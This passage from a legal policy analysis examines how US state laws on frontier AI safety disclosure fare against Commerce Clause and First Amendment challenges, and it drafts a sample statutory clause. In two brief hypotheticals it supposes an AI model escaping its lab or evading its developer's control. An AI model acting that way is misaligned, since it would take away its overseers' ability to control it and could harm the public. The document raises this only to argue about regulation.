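Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on September 4. He reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner if it had feared irreparable harm, and that the public interest strongly favored the state (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's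 *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it is unclear whether the speech claim persuaded the judges or they simply wanted to preserve the status quo.

Frank's ruling is a warning to developers who delay suing. xAI had waited less than three months after the law was enacted. New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March 2026, so a company that sues at the end of December will have waited nine months, and the state will cite Frank's ruling against it. The Eighth Circuit's order makes the ruling less useful to the state but does not reject Frank's reasoning.

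### Why laws on model outputs are different

The speech arguments differ because Minnesota's law restricts what a company's product may create, while the frontier laws and AB 2013 only require the company to provide information about its product. xAI says Minnesota's ban is too broad because it has no exceptions for consent, parody or artistic expression, and its lawyer suggested that legislators could fix the ban by focusing on consent and distribution. Those changes would not help a developer that objects to publishing its opinion of catastrophic risk.

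A company can also adjust outputs from state to state more easily than it can adjust a safety framework. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines. It could not suspend a safety framework in the same way. This difference makes output laws easier for states to defend under the Commerce Clause, although they may be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

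Federal law also differs between the two subjects. Congress has passed statutes on fake intimate images, which the Department could compare with Minnesota's ban, but nothing comparable on safety disclosures by frontier developers. If the Eighth Circuit strikes down the nudification ban, the decision will therefore have little bearing on SB 53, unless the court's reasoning is broad enough to cover all regulation of AI.

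No federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had been reported by early December 2026. The Department's record suggests that it prefers to join a case a company has already started, and no company has sued over these laws. The Department would also have to challenge them without the equal-protection argument it used in Colorado.

### What Congress is considering

Congress could settle most of these disputes, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the provision. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

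The proposal most similar to the state frontier laws is a House draft that Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released on June 4, 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

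Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft would be stricter on developers than any state frontier law, none of which lets an official stop a release.

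Neither draft had become law by early December. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will control the next one. Sponsors could reintroduce either proposal, but they would have to negotiate it with the new majority.

### How a federal statute would change the constitutional questions

The effect would depend on what Congress did with the states' power and whether it created duties of its own.

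| What Congress does | Commerce Clause challenges to state laws | Compelled-speech challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Bars state rules and requires its own disclosures | End for the duties it bars | Shift to the federal disclosures |
| Bars state rules and requires no disclosures | End for the duties it bars | End for the duties it bars |
| Requires disclosures and expressly lets states go further | Largely end, because Congress may permit burdens on interstate commerce | Continue against both federal and state duties |
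| Does nothing | Continue | Continue |

Congress can regulate AI labs in every state, so a national law would remove the objection that one state is governing conduct in another, but the First Amendment problem would remain. If the Constitution forbids Illinois to make a developer publish its estimate of catastrophic risk, it almost certainly forbids Congress to impose the same requirement. A developer that welcomed the House draft because it disliked SB 53 could later make the same speech argument against the federal disclosures.

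A federal law that blocked state rules but required nothing of developers would face a different objection under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on state laws authorizing sports betting because Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures. Congress can usually avoid this problem by giving companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did when it deregulated airlines. The House draft is also safer from this objection than a bare moratorium because it would regulate developers directly.

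Courts would then have to decide which state duties the federal law displaced. Under the House draft's wording, a requirement to follow a safety framework while training a model clearly "targets" development. A ban on misleading the public is much closer to ordinary consumer protection. AB 2013 is harder to place because it applies when a company offers a system to Californians, but the summary it requires describes how the company built that system. xAI could argue that the federal law displaced the summary requirement, and California could answer that it regulates a product on sale.

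Preemption usually stops a state from enforcing a law but doesn't repeal it, so the state can generally enforce the law again when the federal bar expires. If Congress adopted a three-year bar in 2027, Illinois could lose the first two rounds of audits, in 2028 and 2029, and then have to defend the audit requirement in court in 2030.

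## Drafting choices that make safety duties harder to strike down

Unless Congress displaces their laws, states can lower the legal risk of a safety duty by changing how they write it. But almost every change that helps in court also requires less of developers or leaves the public with less information. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed law can create a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend.

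### Whom the law covers

The simplest way to weaken an extraterritoriality claim is to limit a duty to models that a company develops in the state or offers to its residents. Every regulated company then has some activity in the state and can avoid the duty by ending that activity, which also helps the state under *Pike*. AB 2013 and the RAISE Act have such limits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the RAISE Act's limit may help it against legal challenges. SB 53 has no such limit, and Illinois applies its limit only to the ownership filing, though either legislature could fix this by adding one sentence.

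Perault and Ramaswamy argue that New York's wording could cover a company that trained its model elsewhere and never dealt with anyone in New York, because some other business later used the model there. It might even cover a developer that had forbidden use in New York, since users can easily get around such a ban. A legislature could avoid both results by basing the duty on the developer's own conduct, such as offering the model to residents directly or through an authorized company. It could also add a defense for developers that make reasonable efforts to keep a model out of the state.

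With this approach, the law misses models that never go on sale. A lab that uses its most capable model only for its own research in Texas has no duties under New York's law, although New Yorkers could be among the victims if the model escaped. Better drafting cannot fully close this gap, because a state's authority weakens the more it regulates what labs do outside the state.

A legislature can also limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers, as all three frontier laws do and AB 2013 does not. This weakens both a *Pike* claim and the *Zauderer* argument that a disclosure is unduly burdensome, because the companies that bear the compliance costs can afford them. The $500 million revenue test will matter more as computing gets cheaper and more models exceed 10^26 operations. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports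 that only a handful of models exceeded that level in July 2026, but that analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that small companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A challenger could quote that finding to argue that the law leaves out part of the danger it is meant to reduce. Such an omission counts against a law under the stricter speech tests. California's answer is that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Courts often let a state start with the largest part of a problem, so the law's limited coverage probably helps more than it hurts.

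### Facts and existing practices

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to AI products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. For example, they think a state can more easily defend a requirement to name the sources of training data than one to assess the data for bias.

This advice addresses compelled-speech claims. A factual statement fits more easily within *Zauderer*, and a company that describes what it already does has less reason to complain that the state is dictating what it says. AB 2013 and the basic model reports follow the advice most closely. The framework duty follows it only partly, because developers describe their own procedures but must organize them around ten topics the legislature chose.

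A legislature could drop the ten topics and require each large developer to publish whatever written procedures it uses to decide whether a model is safe, or to state that it has none. That would remove the state's categories, which were much of the problem in *X Corp.*, where the Ninth Circuit blocked required reports on hate speech and misinformation. But a company could then comply in one sentence. Readers could not compare developers, and a company that had never considered the risks of using its models internally would not have to mention them. SB 53's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting," so a challenger could also question whether the law serves that aim if each company reports different information.

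A better compromise is to keep the topics but require developers to report events. A law could require a developer to disclose whether it tested its most capable model before employees began using it, when it did so, and who ran the tests, rather than how it approaches the risks of internal use. Readers could compare the answers, and a company could not easily evade the questions. But readers would not see the company's reasoning, which can reveal more than a list of tests. For example, the list would make a developer look careful even if it had ignored all the results.

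Perault and Ramaswamy object that some state proposals make developers assess a model's risks without its benefits. A legislature can easily answer that objection by letting companies add any context they like. It can also ask for information without requiring it. SB 53 and the Illinois act encourage disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. No one can challenge such a request as compelled speech, but companies can ignore it.

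### A purpose that fits the disclosure

Judges are more likely to treat a disclosure as commercial speech if customers would use it. A legislature can therefore make a disclosure duty easier to defend by explaining in the statute who needs the information and why. The state can also cite that explanation to argue that the law directly advances a substantial interest under *Central Hudson*, or that it benefits residents under *Pike*.

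The frontier laws do little to explain the purpose of their safety duties. SB 53's findings mention consumers, competition and public trust, but do not explain how a customer would use a safety framework. The Illinois act has no findings at all, so the state's lawyers would have to establish its purpose from debates and other records.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supplies some of the missing argument. Drawing partly on the history of consumer products, it concludes that transparency can help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better decisions. Challengers can also quote the report, because it acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are and that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. More direct evidence would help a state more, and legislators could gather it before voting on a bill by asking hospitals, banks and school districts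 which facts they check before buying an AI system, and asking developers how much it costs to supply them.

Informing consumers is a weak justification for disclosure rules about catastrophic risk. Most people an engineered virus might kill would not be customers of the company whose model helped make it. A business that buys a chatbot to write advertisements gains little from knowing how the model handles questions about nerve agents. Some customers have a stake, such as a power company that wants to know, before connecting a model to the grid, whether it has ever evaded its developer's control. But customers' interests do not explain why a developer should describe how it protects the weights of a model it has never released.

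A legislature would do better to give different duties different purposes. It could require facts about products in order to inform customers, and require reports on incidents and internal use in order to protect the public. But a court will probably not treat the public-safety reports as commercial speech, so the state should expect strict scrutiny of those reports and keep them short.

### Definite terms

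Precise wording mainly protects a law from a vagueness claim, but it also weakens a company's argument that an unclear rule forces it to disclose too much. The frontier laws define their coverage with numbers, and AB 2013 lets developers give the size of their datasets as a range. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* reports that Judge Bernal, in rejecting xAI's challenge, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already complied with AB 2013 without apparent difficulty. Competitors' compliance is useful evidence that a term is clear enough, although it does not prove that they disclosed as much as the law requires.

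Some important terms are imprecise. Crowell & Moring points out that the Illinois act requires a new report for "substantially" modified models without defining the term. All three frontier laws require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which solves much of the problem for them. A smaller frontier developer has no framework, so it has to guess which modifications qualify.

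The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also appears to contain a cross-reference mistake. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but developers send those reports under section 1422. A judge would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, but a company that must hand over sensitive information should not have to rely on that interpretation.

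Precise definitions can be too rigid. A company can stop training just short of a numerical threshold, and a fixed list of dangers will omit new ones. SB 53 partly addresses this by having the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. Only the legislature can make the changes, though, so a threshold may remain out of date for years.

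New York's agency has more freedom because it can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider new reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to clarify the act or keep it current. But a new publication rule could raise its own First Amendment problem, and developers cannot yet know what the agency will require. It would be legally safer to let the agency clarify existing duties and leave new public disclosure requirements to the legislature, though the state would then respond more slowly to new dangers.

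### Sending sensitive reports to an agency

All three frontier laws keep incident reports and internal-use assessments confidential. Confidentiality narrows the speech duty, because the company does not have to deliver a message to the public, and it reduces the risk that the state will destroy a trade secret. Courts may still apply strict scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit did to confidential reports in *NetChoice*.

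California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to government records. In SB 53, the legislature justified keeping developers' reports to the state confidential by explaining that releasing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. That finding supports the duties to report confidentially but could weaken the case for the duties to publish. A developer required to publish its risk assessment results would ask why the same reasoning does not apply to those results. The legislature could prepare an answer by explaining which results outsiders need and how they would use them.

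The public learns much less when assessments stay confidential. Outside researchers cannot spot a weak assessment they have never seen, and an agency with few experts may miss it too. The state can partly make up for this by publishing its own analysis, which compels no company to speak. The agencies in New York and Illinois may include in their yearly reports any information they consider relevant to frontier model safety. New York's agency could therefore write that several developers had found the same weakness in their monitoring, without naming them. SB 53 does not expressly provide for such an analysis in California's yearly incident report, but California could add that power without creating a new duty for developers.

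### Letting developers redact

Redaction lets a state require publication while protecting particular details. It helps most against a claim that the state has taken a trade secret without paying for it. It also helps under *Central Hudson*, because the state can show that it did not demand more than it needed. The frontier laws allow redactions needed to comply with another law, so a developer is less likely to have to break a federal secrecy rule to obey a state disclosure rule.

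Letting the company decide first what to redact is risky. It could remove the score at which it considers a model dangerous, describe the missing text as "security information," and leave readers unable to tell whether the framework is meaningful. In California and New York, no one routinely checks the unredacted version. The Illinois auditor may see it, but the state receives a redacted audit report.

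To make redactions harder to abuse, a legislature could list facts that a developer may never redact, such as a model's release date or whether an outside evaluator tested it. It could also require the developer to give the agency the full document confidentially, so that officials could check whether each redaction was necessary. This second measure would create another copy that hackers could steal, and companies would understandably object to sending a small state office the details of how they protect their model weights. Having officials read the document at the developer's office instead would reduce that risk but take more staff time.

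AB 2013 has no redaction clause. Adding one would answer much of xAI's trade-secret claim, but developers would probably use it to hide the names of their data sources. That would leave artists looking for their own work with even less information, since the act, as Popular AI notes, does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

### Regulating conduct directly

A state can avoid many First Amendment problems by telling a company what to do instead of what to write. A requirement to test a model before release regulates conduct, even if engineers record the results. The existing duty to follow a published framework similarly regulates conduct, but a company can reduce its obligations by promising less in the framework.

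An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which Perault and Ramaswamy criticized, required "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The amended act dropped that requirement. The old wording would have given the state a way to challenge a reckless release, but companies could reasonably have asked what counted as appropriate.

A direct safety rule is easier to defend under the First Amendment but harder under the Commerce Clause, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. If two states required incompatible safeguards, the developer might have to leave one state, and the case would resemble *Bibb*, in which the Supreme Court struck down Illinois's unusual mudguard rule. A detailed testing rule could also become obsolete quickly, since researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities.

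A statute's wording can reduce these burdens. A ban on offering untested models to residents regulates local offers, much as California regulates local pork sales, while a ban on training them anywhere regulates work in other states. A legislature could also name the danger but let the developer choose the test, so that one test could satisfy several states. This would give the state less assurance, because a company could choose an easy test. The legislature should also avoid prescribing what a model may tell users, since that would bring back the speech problem in a more serious form.

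### Matching other states

Using the same definitions as other states helps mainly against a *Pike* claim, because each additional law adds less cost and the challenger has less evidence that the rules conflict. The title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that New York rewrote its law for this reason. Connecticut has adopted the same computing and revenue thresholds in a new law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Wilson Sonsini.

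Crowell & Moring think the three frontier laws are similar enough for a company to run a single compliance program. OpenAI appears to agree. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with all three states' requirements. The framework is useful evidence for the states, though it is better evidence of OpenAI's costs than of those for a company just over the revenue threshold.

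States can also stop their own cities and counties from adding to the patchwork of AI rules. SB 53 preempts local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

States that match one another's laws may give up useful protections and copy mistakes. MultiState reports that the final RAISE Act left out the audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included. Illinois copied most of SB 53's framework provision, including its failure to mention any connection to the state. If a court objected to the shared wording on publishing risk assessments, all three laws would be at risk, because common definitions don't answer a compelled-speech claim.

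### Accepting an equivalent federal standard

A state can also let a company comply with its law by meeting a similar federal standard. This reduces duplicate work, which helps the law under *Pike*, and makes it harder to argue that the law conflicts with federal policy. Such a provision cannot protect a state law that Congress has expressly preempted.

The three frontier laws use the same basic procedure. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the statute's conditions, and a developer can then declare that it will rely on that federal standard. From then on, meeting the standard counts as complying with the state law, and failing to meet it violates the state law. Even voluntary federal guidance can therefore bind a company that chooses to rely on it, until the company withdraws its declaration.

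The clauses differ in scope:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties the federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole act |
| What the standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, the approach to catastrophic risk, and outside audits |
| Must the agency designate a standard? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes, if one qualifies |
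| Does the state get copies of federal incident reports? | Not required | Yes, at the same time | Not required |

New York's clause is the best of the three for incident reporting. The company prepares one report, and the state still learns about a dangerous incident as soon as federal officials do. In California, a developer could comply with state law by reporting only to the federal government, and state emergency officials would depend on a federal agency to tell them about the incident.

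The Illinois clause offers more relief but is harder to use. No federal law yet requires frontier developers to undergo comparable audits, so the agency probably has nothing to designate. If Congress created such a system, the clause could reduce what the public learns, because none of its conditions expressly requires the federal standard to make anything public. A court might read the requirement of "substantially equivalent" audits to include publishing the results, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding publication to the conditions.

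Another Illinois bill would instead accept a developer's agreement to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or certain agreements with a federal agency. That would spare global companies more paperwork, but it would let officials in Brussels or Washington change what Illinois residents receive. AB 2013 has no equivalence clause, but it may eventually need one because House members have introduced a bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for training data.

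### Making the parts separable

Severability limits what the state loses if a court strikes down one duty, though it does not make any duty more constitutional. A general severability clause helps, but the way the statute is organized matters at least as much. California's climate law sorted emissions into defined groups, which made it easier for the Ninth Circuit to treat them differently.

The frontier laws put the duties to write, follow and publish a framework in a single sentence. A legislature could put each duty in its own subsection, so that a ruling against publication would leave the others clearly in force. It could also require the developer to file the framework with the agency if a court blocks publication.

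A challenger could cite a fallback to confidential filing as proof that the legislature considered filing good enough, and so had a less restrictive alternative to publication. To guard against this, the legislature should explain what publication achieves that filing does not. Putting each duty in a separate clause also makes it easier for a judge to strike the most informative one, since the rest of the law will survive.

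### How the choices affect one another

The table estimates how each choice affects the three main claims against a state law.

| Choice | Extraterritoriality | *Pike* | Compelled speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require an in-state connection | Helps a lot | Helps | No effect |
| Ask for facts and existing practices | No effect | Helps a little | Helps a lot |
| Link disclosures to customers' decisions, with evidence | Helps a little | Helps | Helps for facts about products |
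| Send reports to an agency | No effect | Little effect | Helps with tailoring, but **weakens the link to customers** |
| Allow redaction | No effect | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Regulate conduct directly | **Can hurt** | **Hurts** | Helps a lot |
| Use definite terms | No effect | Helps a little | Helps, unless the state **chooses contested topics** |
| Cover only the largest developers | No effect | Helps | Lighter burden, but **omits some risks** |
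| Match other states | No effect | Helps a lot | No effect |
| Accept a federal equivalent | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Make clauses severable | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

Some drafting choices weaken the defense of others. A state cannot easily defend a report as information for customers if customers will never see it. If the state keeps the report secret, it should defend the requirement on public safety grounds and be ready to meet strict scrutiny. Listing the topics a report must cover can protect a law from a vagueness claim, but it can also strengthen the objection that the state is dictating what companies discuss. This conflict is smaller when the topics are past events rather than opinions.

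Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a disclosure rule's burden on speech also counts as a burden on commerce under *Pike*, even if the rule does not violate the First Amendment. Courts might be reluctant to count the same harm under both doctrines. If they did count it under both, writing the rule to require facts instead of opinions would help the state defend against both claims.

### Rewriting a weak clause

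Suppose a legislature is considering this invented clause:

> Every developer of an artificial intelligence model shall publish on its website its opinion of the harm its models may cause to society.

Almost every claim discussed so far would work against a law that applies to developers anywhere, covers a student's model as well as a frontier lab's, and demands an opinion on a disputed subject. If the law also refers to "harm to society" without defining it, a company cannot tell whether the phrase includes lost jobs, political bias or only physical danger.

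The first revision answers the extraterritoriality claim:

> A developer that offers an artificial intelligence model to residents of this State shall publish on its website its opinion of the harm that model may cause to society.

Each company now offers a model in the state, and the opinion concerns that model. The public no longer learns anything about models that companies keep for internal use.

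The legislature then limits the clause to large frontier developers and frontier models, using California's definitions. This weakens the *Pike* claim by exempting small companies and avoiding a new set of thresholds. It also excludes many products that cause ordinary harm, such as a small company's tool for making fake intimate images.

The next change answers the compelled-speech and vagueness claims by replacing the opinion with facts:

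> A large frontier developer that offers a frontier model to residents of this State shall publish the date and result of each test it ran before release to determine whether the model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

A developer can report a test without agreeing that the danger is likely, but this revision loses the most information. The public would no longer learn what the developer thinks of its own product, the clause would no longer cover unemployment, misinformation or cyberattacks, and a developer that ran no tests would have nothing to publish.

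The legislature could close that last gap by requiring a test, which is a rule about conduct. It could then move the results to a confidential report, because detailed scores could help malicious users or mislead other readers. Redaction, a federal equivalent and separate subsections deal with most of the remaining objections. The finished clause might read:

> (a) A large frontier developer may not offer a frontier model to residents of this State until it has tested whether the model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may choose the test.
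>
> (b) When it first offers the model, the developer shall publish the name and date of each test and state whether an outside evaluator took part. It may add any context it wishes.
>
> (c) Within 30 days, the developer shall send the Agency a summary of the results. The summary is exempt from public-records requests.
>
> (d) The developer may withhold the name of a test from publication if necessary to protect a trade secret or public safety. It shall state its reason and give the name to the Agency in confidence.
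>
> (e) If the Agency designates a federal requirement as equivalent to a duty in this section, a developer that meets the requirement complies with that duty. The developer shall send the Agency a copy of any test results it reports to a federal authority.
>
> (f) Each subsection, and each application of it, is severable.

The legislature would also add findings. For subsection (b), it could cite evidence that hospitals, schools and other buyers want to know whether anyone has tested a model for serious dangers. For subsections (a) and (c), it would rely on public safety and cite tests in which models gave useful help with weapons.

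This version is much safer in court, but developers could still challenge it. They would argue that subsection (a) burdens interstate commerce because a lab must delay a national release or leave the state out until it has run a test. The state could answer that any serious test would meet the requirement, and that the same test could satisfy other states. In the Ninth Circuit, a challenger would compare subsection (c) to the confidential reports in *NetChoice*. The state could reply that subsection (c) requires completed test results rather than predictions, though a court might still apply strict scrutiny.

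The public loses the developer's opinion and the test scores. Losing the opinion may matter less than it seems, since a company could have satisfied the original clause by writing that the benefits of its models outweigh the harms. Losing the scores is more serious, because a reader would know that a company had tested its model for weapons risks in March, but not whether the model had passed.
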